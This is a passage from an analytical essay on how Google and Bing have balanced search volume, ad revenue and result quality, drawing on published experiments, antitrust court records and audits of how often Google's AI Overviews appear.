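In October 2021, fifteen years after Mayer's talk, Google adopted something close to the commenter's proposal by introducing continuous scrolling on phones for most English-language searches in the United States. When a user reached the bottom of the results page, the next page loaded automatically, for up to about four pages. Most people who want more information look at up to four pages, according to Google's *Continuous scrolling comes to Search on mobile*. Google extended the feature to desktop computers in December 2022, with up to six pages of results (9to5Google, *Google switching to continuous scrolling for desktop Search results*).

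Google began removing continuous scroll from its search results on 25 June 2024, first on desktop and then on phones. Schwartz, in *Google dropping continuous scroll in search results*, reported that Google said it wanted to serve results faster on more searches instead of loading results users had not asked for, and that loading results automatically had not significantly increased satisfaction.

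The second reason applies to the test of 30 results. If longer pages often saved people from rewording their queries, satisfaction should have risen at least a little. But Google's ranking had improved greatly since 2006, so fewer people may have needed the eleventh result by then. Google also kept continuous scrolling on phones for well over two years, and it would probably not have done so if longer lists alone reduced its searches by a fifth. Search Engine Land's *More Than 10 Is The New 10 Blue Links For Bing* reported that Bing, too, decided in 2012 to keep showing more than ten results on some pages after experimenting with it.

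There is little evidence on ads. When Google introduced continuous scrolling, Mohamed Farid, a product manager at Google Ads, told advertisers that text ads could now appear at the top of the second and later pages, while fewer would appear at the bottom of each page. Farid expected ads to appear more often on phones but get about the same number of clicks, at about the same price. The click-through rate would therefore fall without any loss of revenue. This was a launch-day forecast, and the actual results could have differed.

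Some marketers suspected that Google dropped continuous scrolling to earn more from ads. Brett Tabke, who founded a conference for search marketers, argued in Search Engine Journal that the change would keep more clicks on the first page and so send a higher percentage of them to ads and Google's own services, but he gave no data. If continuous scrolling left ad clicks flat, as Farid forecast, removing it should not have changed them much either.

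### When worse results raised revenue

Mayer's test left open whether fewer searches meant that users were worse off. A bug in a Bing experiment provides a clearer case, because Microsoft knew that it had given some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

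Their explanation is that poor organic results force people to search again and make the ads look better by comparison. The figures are consistent with both effects, since users searched more and each search brought in more revenue. If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The two-second slowdown, by contrast, reduced both searches and revenue. Poor organic results also help ads in Taylor's model, where users click the ad first unless the organic link is better.

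The bug exposed a conflict in Bing's goals. Its executives wanted to increase revenue per search and Bing's share of searches across all search engines. The bug was a great success if judged by queries and revenue during the experiment, so a company that aimed to maximize those figures would make its results worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that earns more at first by raising its prices but loses customers later.

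To find a better goal, Kohavi and colleagues broke down the number of distinct queries in a month into users, sessions per user and queries per session, which are the first three factors of the revenue product. The same query repeated within half an hour counts as one distinct query. They recommended treating each factor differently.

The experimenters decide how many users to put in each group, so the number of users can't show whether people like a change. Kohavi and colleagues do assume, though, that a better search engine will attract more users in time.

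Queries per session should usually fall when a search engine helps people finish tasks faster, but people who give up also make fewer queries. A search engine should therefore try to minimise queries only among people who complete their task. Tasks are hard to identify in a search engine's records, so sessions serve as a substitute, though one session can include several tasks.

Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues made this measure a key part of the criterion Bing used to judge its experiments. They also wanted revenue to grow, but without reducing measures such as sessions per user.

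Each user of the imaginary search engine from earlier has 20 sessions a month with 2 searches each, or 40 searches. Suppose a bug worsens the results and raises searches per session to 2.2, so each user makes 44 searches a month. If the poor results later cut sessions to 17, the total falls to 37.4, below the original 40. Sessions need to fall by only about 9% to cancel a 10% rise in searches per session.

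The revenue gain takes much longer to cancel out. If revenue per session rises by 30%, sessions must fall by about 23% before monthly revenue drops below its original level. In the lifetime-value formula, the gain disappears if the share of users who leave after each visit also rises by 30%, for instance from 10% to 13%. Kohavi and colleagues expected long-run losses to outweigh the gain, but the bug provides no measurement of those losses. Other researchers at Microsoft measured them by deliberately degrading search results.

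### A deliberately inferior ranking

Between January and March 2011, Microsoft gave some users of a large US search engine an older, less accurate ranking system for 47 days. Nothing else on the page changed. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, analysed the records of the 2.2 million users in this group and a comparison group. A search for "yahoo email", for example, normally returned the email login page first, but the degraded ranking put Yahoo's home page first, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia page.

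Almost every query had at least one different result in its top ten, but the first few results often stayed the same, so the average user noticed less difference than one might expect.

On the first day, users with the inferior ranking made 3.66 unique queries per session, about 2.5% more than the control group's 3.57. Song and colleagues rescaled their absolute figures to protect company data, so the percentage is more meaningful than the counts. The difference stayed at about 1% for the first two weeks. Fewer of these users' queries led to a successful click, defined as one where the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, and they were quicker to try another query.

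In one pair of sessions, two people searched for "free credit report" and ended up on the same government page. The person with the normal ranking got there from that query, while the person with the inferior ranking opened another website first and needed at least two more searches. The second person therefore made more searches and more organic clicks, even though the service was worse.

Sessions per user responded much more slowly. They appeared to rise for the first three days and then declined, and the cumulative difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A one-week test would have shown more searches and no clear fall in return visits. By the end, users in the degraded group had searched on 0.335% fewer days. The time between a user's first and last active day was about the same in both groups, so there was no sign that more people had stopped using the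 search engine altogether.

These averages include many people who saw no serious change, so Song and colleagues looked for users who had seen very bad results. Human assessors rated the results for queries whose rankings differed, and the researchers selected about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse. They then compared 5,134 users in the degraded group who first made one of these queries after the third week with 5,287 similar control users who made the same queries but saw the better results.

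The two groups behaved alike until then. Once users started seeing the bad results, their sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. For six or seven days they made more unique queries in total than the control group, because they struggled to find things. Over the following weeks they made fewer, because they came back less often.

They also searched more often for particular websites, such as "facebook". These navigational queries rose from about 40% of their searches to 64% on day 40. People seem to have kept using the search engine for easy requests and taken harder ones elsewhere, or dropped them. Their click-through rate fell sharply at first, then recovered to about the control group's level, because navigational queries nearly always lead to a click. A company that watched only the click-through rate might have concluded that the problem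 had gone away.

This second analysis has some weaknesses. Song and colleagues tried several thresholds for how much worse the results had to be, but reported only one. They also compared people who had encountered one or two bad queries with people who had encountered more. Those who had encountered more made more navigational queries, as one would expect, but their sessions per user were not significantly lower. A clear link between more exposure and fewer sessions would have strengthened the case.

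Worse results had only a small effect on how often the average user returned. If sessions fell by roughly the same 0.3% as active days, and queries per session rose by about 1%, the degraded group made more searches over the whole 47 days than the control group. Even an experiment of nearly seven weeks might therefore have suggested that the worse ranking increased query volume. The fall of up to 20% among people who met very bad results suggests that the penalty can become serious, but it is still smaller than the 23% fall that would cancel a 30% gain in revenue per session. The two figures come from different changes to the results, and Song and colleagues did not report revenue, so this doesn't prove that poor results are profitable, but it does show that the commercial penalty for them is harder to find in data than Kohavi and colleagues' comparison with a shop would suggest.

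Search engines can get an earlier warning from other measures. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would search more or less often in the following week. With past session counts alone, its predictions were about as accurate as chance. Adding clicks, session length and similar signals raised accuracy to 72% for frequent users, and clicks were among the most useful signals. Relying on clicks is a problem with AI answers, though, because a person who reads a complete answer and leaves without clicking produces much the same signals as one who found nothing.

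### How users learn to ignore ads

The same lag between immediate and eventual behaviour occurs with ads. A search engine that adds more ads to the page usually gets more ad clicks that day. But users gradually learn to ignore ads if the ads are poor, and become more willing to click if they are good. Researchers at Google called these effects ads blindness and sightedness.

These learned changes are hard to measure because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explained how Google separated the learned changes from the immediate effect. Google showed two groups of users different ads for several months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to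 come from what users had learned during those months.

That method gives no results until the experiment ends, so the researchers added a second one. Google showed one group the new ads for the whole period and, each day, showed them to a new randomly chosen group for that day only. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the first had seen them before, so comparing the groups daily let the researchers track users' learning during the experiment. A typical study took about three months.

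In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. It roughly followed the curve

**change after *t* days = final change × (1 − e^(−*kt*))**

where *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten tests. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that users complete half of the change in 30 days. A two-week test would then capture only about 28% of it, and a three-month test almost 88%.

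This can reverse a business decision. Suppose the ads on a results page together get an average of 0.15 clicks. The engine removes half of the ads, and clicks fall immediately to 0.13, since most people clicked the top ones anyway. Users now see better ads on average and gradually become more willing to click. After two weeks, their willingness has risen by only about 5.5%, and the average is 0.137 clicks. Over the following months, the increase in willingness reaches 20% and the average rises to 0.156, slightly more than before the ads were removed. A company that ended the experiment after two weeks would conclude that removing ads had reduced ad clicks by about 9%, and would restore the ads.

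Google made two changes because of this research. In 2011 it altered the auction formula so that an ad's ranking also reflected the long-term effect of showing it, with more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. In the earlier shoe shop example, Shop B's ad was worth up to 12 cents per search and Shop A's 8 cents. If Shop B's website disappoints people, and this costs the engine 5 cents in later ad clicks, B's ad is worth only 7 cents and A gets the slot. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile results pages by about 50% over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), by Hohnhold and colleagues, describes the effects of this cut on both users and business as positive. The paper also found that users' learning depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, including both the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to.

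Bing also let advertisers add several links to a single ad, so that users could go directly to the right part of a shop's website. Revenue rose, but measures of user engagement fell, probably because the larger ads took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer ads per query. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) reports that the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable harm to users.

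All of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang worked in Google's search ads group. Their research also leaves out part of what determines revenue, because experiments that divide users into groups can't capture how advertisers respond when they bid for both groups. If Google removes half the ad slots for everyone, advertisers may bid more for the remaining ones, which would make the change more profitable than it appeared in the experiment. Although one search engine had too many ads on phones, removing ads stops raising revenue at some point, because each removal loses more clicks than users' better opinion of the remaining ads can bring back.

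Google's models from these studies could predict how users would respond to different ad loads and ranking formulas, but not to changes in page design, which Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to model. Adding an AI answer above the ads changes the page design. Users may also learn over months to rely on AI answers or to skip them, just as they learn about ads, so results from the first weeks after a launch could be misleading about the eventual effect on both organic and ad clicks. Hohnhold and colleagues suggested that their method would work for the use of page features and for visits to websites, so a search engine could apply it to AI answers.

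### Why a rise in searches is ambiguous

Brutlag treated more searches as a sign of more satisfied users, "all other things being equal". That condition held in the delay experiments because both groups got the same results, so a person who searched less because of a delay had not found the answer any sooner. In the Bing experiments the results differed, and more searches meant that people were having trouble. An AI answer also changes the content of the page, so the reasoning from the delay experiments doesn't apply to it.

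Suppose two search engines each start with 20 sessions per user and 2 searches per session, and both add AI answers. At the first, people find what they need with fewer searches and return more often. At the second, the answers confuse people, so they search more per session but return less often.

| | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 2.00 | 40.0 |
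| First engine, better answers | 21 (+5%) | 1.94 (−3%) | 40.7 |
| Second engine, worse answers | 19.4 (−3%) | 2.10 (+5%) | 40.7 |

Both companies can announce that searches have grown by nearly 2%, about the growth in US queries that Reid reported for the period since AI Overviews arrived. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from that figure alone. The second engine may even earn more at first, as Bing did, if advertisers want the additional searches. Internal emails later disclosed in court show that Google's staff argued about this weakness of query counts in 2019.

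A fall in searches is no easier to interpret. It could mean that people needed one search instead of several, that they gave up, or that they moved to a chatbot. Answer boxes, the short answers that search engines showed before generative AI, raised the same question.

Splitting query volume into sessions and searches per session helps, but a rise in searches per session can still have different causes. A person who asks about a weedkiller and then about its safety for dogs may be curious, and happy to have learned enough to ask the second question. The records would look similar if the first answer had been unclear. To tell these cases apart, a search engine would have to know whether the later query was a new question or another attempt at the old one, and whether the person eventually got a correct answer.

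Sessions per user can mislead too. They appeared to rise for three days after Microsoft degraded its ranking, perhaps because people came back to unfinished tasks. They may also barely fall when results get worse if users have no good alternative or rarely change their phone's default search engine. The 30-minute rule for ending a session suits short visits to a page of links better than a conversation with AI Mode, which a user might leave open all afternoon and return to several times. If an engine counts each return as a new session, one conversation can look like growing loyalty.

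Even with a good measure, detecting a small effect takes a very large experiment. Microsoft's test had 2.2 million users and found a difference of a third of one percent in active days. Running an experiment longer does not always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the range of uncertainty did not narrow over time. A study with a few thousand volunteers could easily miss such a small effect on how often people return, though it could detect a large change in how many links they click.

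## Court records on how Google weighed searches against revenue

In early 2019, some Google executives wanted more searches because each one is a chance to show ads. Others warned that a search engine can lose searches by helping people find things faster. Their emails became public through *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case that the Department of Justice and a group of states brought in 2020.

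Emails and testimony like these are good evidence of what managers wanted, which numbers they watched and which trade-offs they discussed. But lawyers chose the exhibits to support a case, and the public copies omit many figures. The records from 2019 and 2020 cover revenue and the number of searches. They predate AI Overviews by years, so they can't show how AI answers affect clicks, searches or the time people spend searching.

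### The code yellow

On 1 February 2019, Google's finance staff asked the search team to aim for about three million more daily users on desktop computers in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a vice president of engineering in search, refused to commit to such a precise target because the team had no reliable way to reach it. A finance executive replied that the ads team was thinking of calling a "code yellow", Google's name for an emergency that takes priority over other work. The emails are from a thread titled *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019).

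Four days later, the ads executives Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman declared the code yellow. Search revenue had been weak for some time, and they expected to end the quarter well short of plan. Their email, *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), gave three causes:

1. The number of searches was growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, and Google's Chrome browser might be partly responsible.
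2. Google was releasing changes meant to raise revenue slightly later than it had the year before.
3. Some advertisers and industries were weak, including US financial services and car companies.

They asked the search and Chrome teams to urgently analyze the slowdown in searches. A core group would meet three times a week until Google had hit its forecast for at least a week and was on track with its planned revenue launches. Dischler asked the recipients not to share the email widely, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

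Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed, according to *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, a Bloomberg report carried in The Star.

Ben Gomes, then head of search, objected the next morning. He wrote to Thakur and Nick Fox, another search executive, that they were "getting too close to the money". He was happy to aim for more searches and users, and to help investigate lost searches, but he did not want to help investigate lost revenue. He worried that growth was taking attention from privacy and innovation, but added that he "could be persuaded either way". Fox had told him the night before that such requests would probably continue, because search was the company's main source of revenue and revenue was weak.

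The code yellow lasted about seven weeks. The Star reports that it ended in mid-March, while *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, says 22 March. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, credited "heroic RPM engineering" (RPM is revenue per thousand searches) for meeting the revenue targets. He also complained that the number of searches was still weak and said the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Google had therefore closed the immediate gap by earning more from each search, without fixing the first problem on Dischler's list.

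### Query counts as a target

Gomes drafted an angry reply to Raghavan. He wrote that his team could easily increase searches in the short term by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction or improvements to ranking. He showed the draft to colleagues but never sent it. At the trial in 2023, he testified that these were things Google would never do. He also said that he "did not care for queries as a metric", because a better product should help people find answers quickly. An accidental experiment at Bing had already shown that poor results can increase searches.

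Thakur had made a similar argument in February, when Google was planning a company-wide goal to increase commercial searches by 2% that year. Thakur compared Google to a shopping mall, where each store is a task, each product a visitor looks at is a search, and each purchase is an ad click. The search team wanted people to visit the mall often but get through each store efficiently. Visitors might then look at fewer products per trip, but more over time.

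Suppose someone brings 10 tasks a month to Google and needs 3 searches for each, or 30 in total. An improvement that cuts this to 2.7 searches per task lowers the monthly total to 27. If the person later relies on Google more and brings 11.5 tasks a month, the total rises to about 31. A manager with a target for this year's searches sees the 10% drop immediately and may miss the target before the total recovers.

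Fox suggested counting only the changes that increased searches, not those that reduced them. Thakur objected that both kinds affected "the same product and the same user". Separately, the 2% figure was removed from the published goal because a colleague feared a leak would raise investors' expectations.

The Star reports that after the code yellow, Gomes and Raghavan agreed to replace query counts with a measure based on groups of queries. If each group corresponds to one task, the count for the user in the example is 10 before the improvement, 10 immediately after it, and 11.5 later. Making search faster no longer lowers the measure, but the measure alone does not distinguish completed tasks from abandoned ones.

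### The separation between search and ads

Google says its ads systems do not affect organic results. Dischler testified that the search team does not use data from the ads team for ranking, according to a Google statement reproduced in Zitron's *In Response To Google*. Ryan Moulton, a longtime engineer on Google's ranking systems, wrote in 2025 posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable that he never learned how experiments he had set up affected ad revenue.

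This separation keeps revenue data out of ranking decisions, but it doesn't stop executives from asking the search team to increase the number of searches. Fox described Google as a factory where the ads team was responsible for the price of each item and the search team for the quantity. The ads team thought it was doing its part and the search team wasn't. Fox believed the search team's approach was still right, and noted that the ads team's approach had brought strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

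The ads side had been frustrated before. In 2017 there was talk of giving the search team "query quotas", according to an exhibit quoted by Search Engine Journal. Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* points out that an April 2019 presentation described a "strong separation" between the teams but also said they were working together to win back commercial searches.

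That spring, in the thread *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Google executives discussed whether to reverse a change to Chrome's address bar that had reduced searches. Google had made the change about seven months earlier. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed a reversal would be worse for users. Fox also thought the new version was better, but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome, and considered the lost revenue large.

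Sabharwal proposed other ways to increase searches, including better suggestions in the address bar, and wanted to wait two weeks before deciding on the reversal. On 3 May, Dischler asked for a faster decision. The sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter, and Google risked disappointing investors again. Dischler asked how badly they wanted to meet their targets and whether to reconsider the reversal. He did not want staff to hear that they were doing it "because the Ads team needs revenue".

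The thread shows that executives seriously considered undoing an improvement because it reduced searches, but it ends without a decision. In the same email, Dischler wrote that the search team was helping to bring forward a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". This went beyond what Gomes had been willing to do in February, which was to help with lost searches.

### Claims that Google made search worse

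Zitron argued in 2024 that Google's finance and ads teams had "actively worked to make Google worse" to earn more money. His main evidence on ranking was an update Google released in March 2019, about a week before the code yellow ended. After it, some websites regained traffic they had lost in earlier updates. Zitron concluded that Google had probably reversed some of its quality improvements to increase searches, but acknowledged he was guessing.

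Google called this "baseless speculation" and said the update was designed to improve results. Zitron replied that, in an analysis by the software company Sistrix, 75% of the websites that gained had lost ground in 2018. One would also expect that pattern if Google had corrected earlier mistakes. None of the emails links the update to revenue, and Raghavan was still complaining about weak searches after it came out.

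Zitron's point about the appearance of ads has more support. In May 2019, Google replaced the green ad label on phones with a small black one, which made ads look more like organic results. This may have been the layout that Dischler wanted to bring forward, although the email does not describe it. A less noticeable label could increase ad clicks without changing the ranking of organic results.

Another accusation from the trial has less evidence behind it. Megan Gray claimed in Wired that Google secretly replaces people's queries with more profitable ones. Google denied it, and Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* found the claim unsupported.

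### The 2020 quality study

In 2020, Google degraded major parts of its ranking system for about three months to see what would happen if its search results got worse. These parts included Navboost, which learns from users' past clicks, and a system that handles synonyms. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the study but doesn't state how many users took part or explain how Google calculated the effect on worldwide revenue.

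Google measures search quality with a score called IS, based on ratings by human assessors. The experiment tested a drop of one point. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point, so the tested drop was about twice as large. Google did not remove Wikipedia. According to Moulton, the comparison was meant to give people an intuitive sense of the scale.

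Global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99% with the drop in quality. Judge Amit Mehta inferred that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing significant revenue.

Nayak cautioned that the relationship might not stay linear, because a much larger drop in quality could drive away many more users. Moulton objected to the judge's reading of the numbers, which he considered big. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, and that his own work had found that better ranking brought in many more users. He also argued that comparing the quality score with growth understates the effect, because both measures are very noisy. Random errors in a quality score tend to make its relationship with usage look weaker than it is, though this matters less if Google compared revenue directly between randomly chosen groups.

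The loss is small compared with Google's ad revenue but large compared with its search-specific costs other than distribution payments. The court put Google's 2021 ad revenue at just over $146 billion, so a fall of 0.66% to 0.99% would be roughly $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. That year Google paid more than $26 billion to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers. This was nearly four times its other search-specific costs, which must therefore have been about $7 billion. Avoiding a loss of more than a billion dollars would justify spending a lot on quality. But if a drop in quality equivalent to losing two Wikipedias costs Google only about 1% of revenue, most users must have stayed, which is what matters to a court assessing monopoly power.

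Google's three-month study does not support the stronger claim that Google earns more by making its results worse. Revenue fell in that study, although it rose during Bing's accidental experiment. Under the lifetime-value model, Google's result suggests that a user's chance of returning depends only weakly on search quality, so the company loses little if it neglects an improvement. The loss could be larger if Google degraded search for everyone, because the press would notice and rivals could advertise their better results. Google's study changed the ranking of links, so it can't be used to predict how revenue would respond to a fuller AI answer.

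### Ad prices

In 2024 the court called Google's text ad prices "supracompetitive", meaning higher than effective competition would have allowed. The court's monopoly finding did not cover search advertising as a whole, which includes ads on sites such as Amazon. Goodwin notes in *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* that the trial also revealed that Google raised ad prices to meet quarterly revenue goals.

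A company with monopoly power can make up for lost ad clicks by charging more, so steady revenue is weak evidence that clicks have not fallen. In its September 2025 remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, partly to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" the auctions.

### What the court found about AI answers

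The 2025 opinion is the first of the two to deal with AI Overviews. The court found that they had a "generally positive effect on Search" and had potentially strengthened Google's position. It relied on Reid's testimony about query growth and on evidence that people who use AI Overviews are more satisfied with their results. The court could choose a remedy without establishing what AI Overviews had caused.

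The court's evidence on organic clicks was also limited. One Google witness agreed there was a "sentiment" within the company that Google's own search features reduce interactions with other websites' results. The court also cited a document about a drop in these interactions when a related feature, WebAnswers, appeared. It cited no publisher's traffic records for this finding.

The government had asked the court to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their content. The court refused because the request was unrelated to the contracts it had found unlawful and would have involved too much regulation. The refusal concerned the scope of the case and did not establish that publishers had kept their traffic. Studies of browsing panels and website traffic provide more direct evidence on that question.

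The court treated chatbots as a possible threat to Google but not yet a replacement for search. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Google's Gemini app 140 million. But people did not yet often use chatbots for commercial queries, so the searches most at risk were those that earned Google little or nothing directly. Witnesses expected commercial queries to become more common as chatbot companies added shopping features.

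The testimony about Gemini also shows how a company's source of revenue affects what it wants from an answer. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, said that if people have to search after using it, "it's a failure of the product". But Gemini carried no ads at the time, and Hsiao also discussed Google's wish to send Gemini users to its search engine for commercial queries, where it could show them ads.

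### Appeals

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding and argues that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

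ICLE's *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision* criticizes the 2024 opinion on causation. It argues that the government should have had to prove that Google's contracts, rather than users' preference for its results, kept Bing small. If the appeals court agrees, it could overturn the verdict without disputing the emails or the result of the quality study.

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments in the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the 2025 remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google says the government's proposals go beyond what the judge intended.

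## Where AI answers appear and how ads and follow-up prompts are placed

The court records show how Google's managers discussed searches and revenue before AI Overviews existed. Most evidence about what Google has done since comes from the results page. In an audit, researchers automatically submit a list of queries, save the results pages and count what is on them. This measures how often AI answers appear and how many ads accompany them, but it can't measure clicks, time spent or how much people search, because no real user is searching.

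### How often AI Overviews appear

Two large audits found very different rates of AI Overviews in the United States, 67% in 2025 and 13.7% in 2026. The higher figure comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026). Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 11,372 English-language queries on Google for seven countries in October and November 2024, and again in August and September 2025. They sampled the queries from nine collections, including questions people had asked on Google and Quora and shopping searches from Amazon. The US rate rose from 42% to 67%. Since the queries stayed the same, changes in how people search can't explain the rise.

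Xu and colleagues instead collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends every day for 40 days in March and April 2026. They ran each search in a fresh browser with no history. Just over half of the searches were about sport.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of queries. Questions made up 66.5% of Aral and colleagues' queries, compared with 7.6% of Xu and colleagues'. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 audit, Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. If 66.5% of the audit's queries had been questions and these rates had stayed the same, Overviews would have appeared for about 46% of all queries (0.665 × 64.7 + 0.335 × 9.5), which closes three-fifths of the gap. This estimate is approximate because Xu and colleagues identified questions by their first word, while Aral and colleagues used a language model.

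Other samples widen the range. Search Engine Land reported a low figure from the marketing software company Semrush and the data firm Datos. The two highest figures come from *How often Google AI Overviews appears*, by Peec AI, which tracks brands in AI answers, and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which used a curated list.

| Source | Queries | Place and date | Share with an AI Overview |
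|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Land | desktop searches | US, March 2025 | 13% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | US, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 queries, mostly questions | US, August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Peec AI | 500,000 prompts, many about business purchases | April 2026 | 87% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 499 curated English queries | published 2026 | 97% |

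Peec AI left out navigational queries, in which the user wants a particular website. These rarely produce an Overview, so leaving them out raises the rate. Xu and colleagues' rate also rose, from 13.7% to 16.0%, when they counted each distinct query only once.

Longer queries are much more likely to produce an AI summary. In a study of real searches reported by Fortune (2025), 8% of queries with one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. Xu and colleagues found rates of 3.4% for two-word queries and 58.1% for those with six words or more. Testing a list of full questions will therefore overstate how often someone who mostly types two or three words sees an Overview.

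How often Overviews appear also varies by country. In late 2025, Aral and colleagues found them in 229 countries, usually on 55% to 70% of the queries they tested. The rate was only 7.4% in Iceland, and France had none. They used English queries everywhere, so their figure for Brazil may not hold for searches in Portuguese. Language can make a large difference. In the 2026 audit of Baidu and Google, the Chinese search engine Baidu produced AI answers for 82% of Chinese queries but only 4% of English ones. Xu and colleagues' crawler identified itself as a desktop browser, and the Semrush figures are for desktop computers, so rates on phones may differ.

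The rate can change within a few days. The daily rate Xu and colleagues measured reached 32.1% on 2 April 2026, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission.

### Whether Google holds Overviews back where ads earn most

Some marketers think Google protects its revenue by keeping Overviews away from queries that advertisers bid on. In 2025 the marketing software company BrightEdge wrote that Google favoured informational content with "zero ad conflict". It reported Overviews on 60% to 85% of queries like "what is" questions, but on fewer than 20% of queries like "buy X online".

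*Google AI Overviews Decoded*, from Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center, reports an even sharper pattern in a small test. Overviews appeared for 98% of informational queries, 40% of commercial ones (where people compare products), 35% of navigational ones and no transactional ones (where people are ready to buy). The centre took this as a sign that Google keeps traditional results for searches that earn money. But the test had only 160 queries. If 40 of them were transactional, the true rate for that type could still be about 7%.

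Larger datasets show that Overviews have since spread to commercial queries. In *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search*, Harsel (2026) analysed more than 600,000 US desktop keywords for Semrush. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the share of commercial results pages with an Overview grew by 71%, while the share of transactional pages with one fell by 5%. Overviews and ads appeared on the same page about twice as often as a year earlier. Aral and colleagues found a similar increase for shopping queries, from 5% in 2024 to about 16% in 2025 in the seven countries they audited twice. That is still far below the rate for general knowledge queries.

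The figure for navigational queries remained low but also rose, to 15% in those seven countries. According to Search Engine Land's report on the Semrush and Datos data, 88.1% of the queries with an Overview in March 2025 were informational, 8.7% were commercial and 1.4% were navigational. These percentages describe the mix of queries that had an Overview, not the share of commercial queries that had one, which is what the claim about holding back concerns.

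Peec AI's *AI Overviews by query intent* contradicts that claim for one type of valuable query. Overviews appeared for 88.5% of prompts from people close to a decision, such as "Salesforce vs HubSpot", slightly above the average for its sample. Advertisers would pay for many of these clicks. However, Peec AI's prompts look more like detailed questions than ordinary searches, so the result is weak evidence about a search for "crm software".

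Click prices are a more direct test. Harsel divided keywords into four price tiers and found that Overviews were most common in the most expensive tier in nearly every industry. In finance, keywords with an Overview cost advertisers an average of $4.84 a click, compared with $2.14 for those without. The study's summary describes keywords with Overviews as more expensive on average in most industries, but the text lists six of the ten as exceptions.

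Google says that Overviews appear where they help most. Its *About ads and AI Overviews* describes the typical case as a query with "no one right answer", or one where it helps to draw on several web pages. Some of Xu and colleagues' results fit this well. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of queries starting with "how" and 73.4% of those starting with "why", but for only 47.9% starting with "who" and 39.8% starting with "did". Their finding that the rate jumped on the day of the Artemis launch fits less well with Google's statement that it limits Overviews on rapidly evolving topics.

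Google also withholds Overviews for reasons unrelated to usefulness or ads. Overviews appeared for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link the increase to a change in US government policy on misinformation, but their snapshots were taken months apart, so they can't date the increase precisely or show what caused it.

Both explanations predict few Overviews for a search such as "pickup truck for sale", because the page earns money from ads and the person wants to see trucks for sale, not read a summary. The explanations conflict for a question such as "which credit card is best for a student with no credit history?", which is complex and also valuable to advertisers. If Google mainly wanted to protect ad clicks, it would not show Overviews for such questions. The growth of Overviews on commercial queries, especially in finance (231% in six months), is evidence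 against that simple version of the ad-protection explanation.

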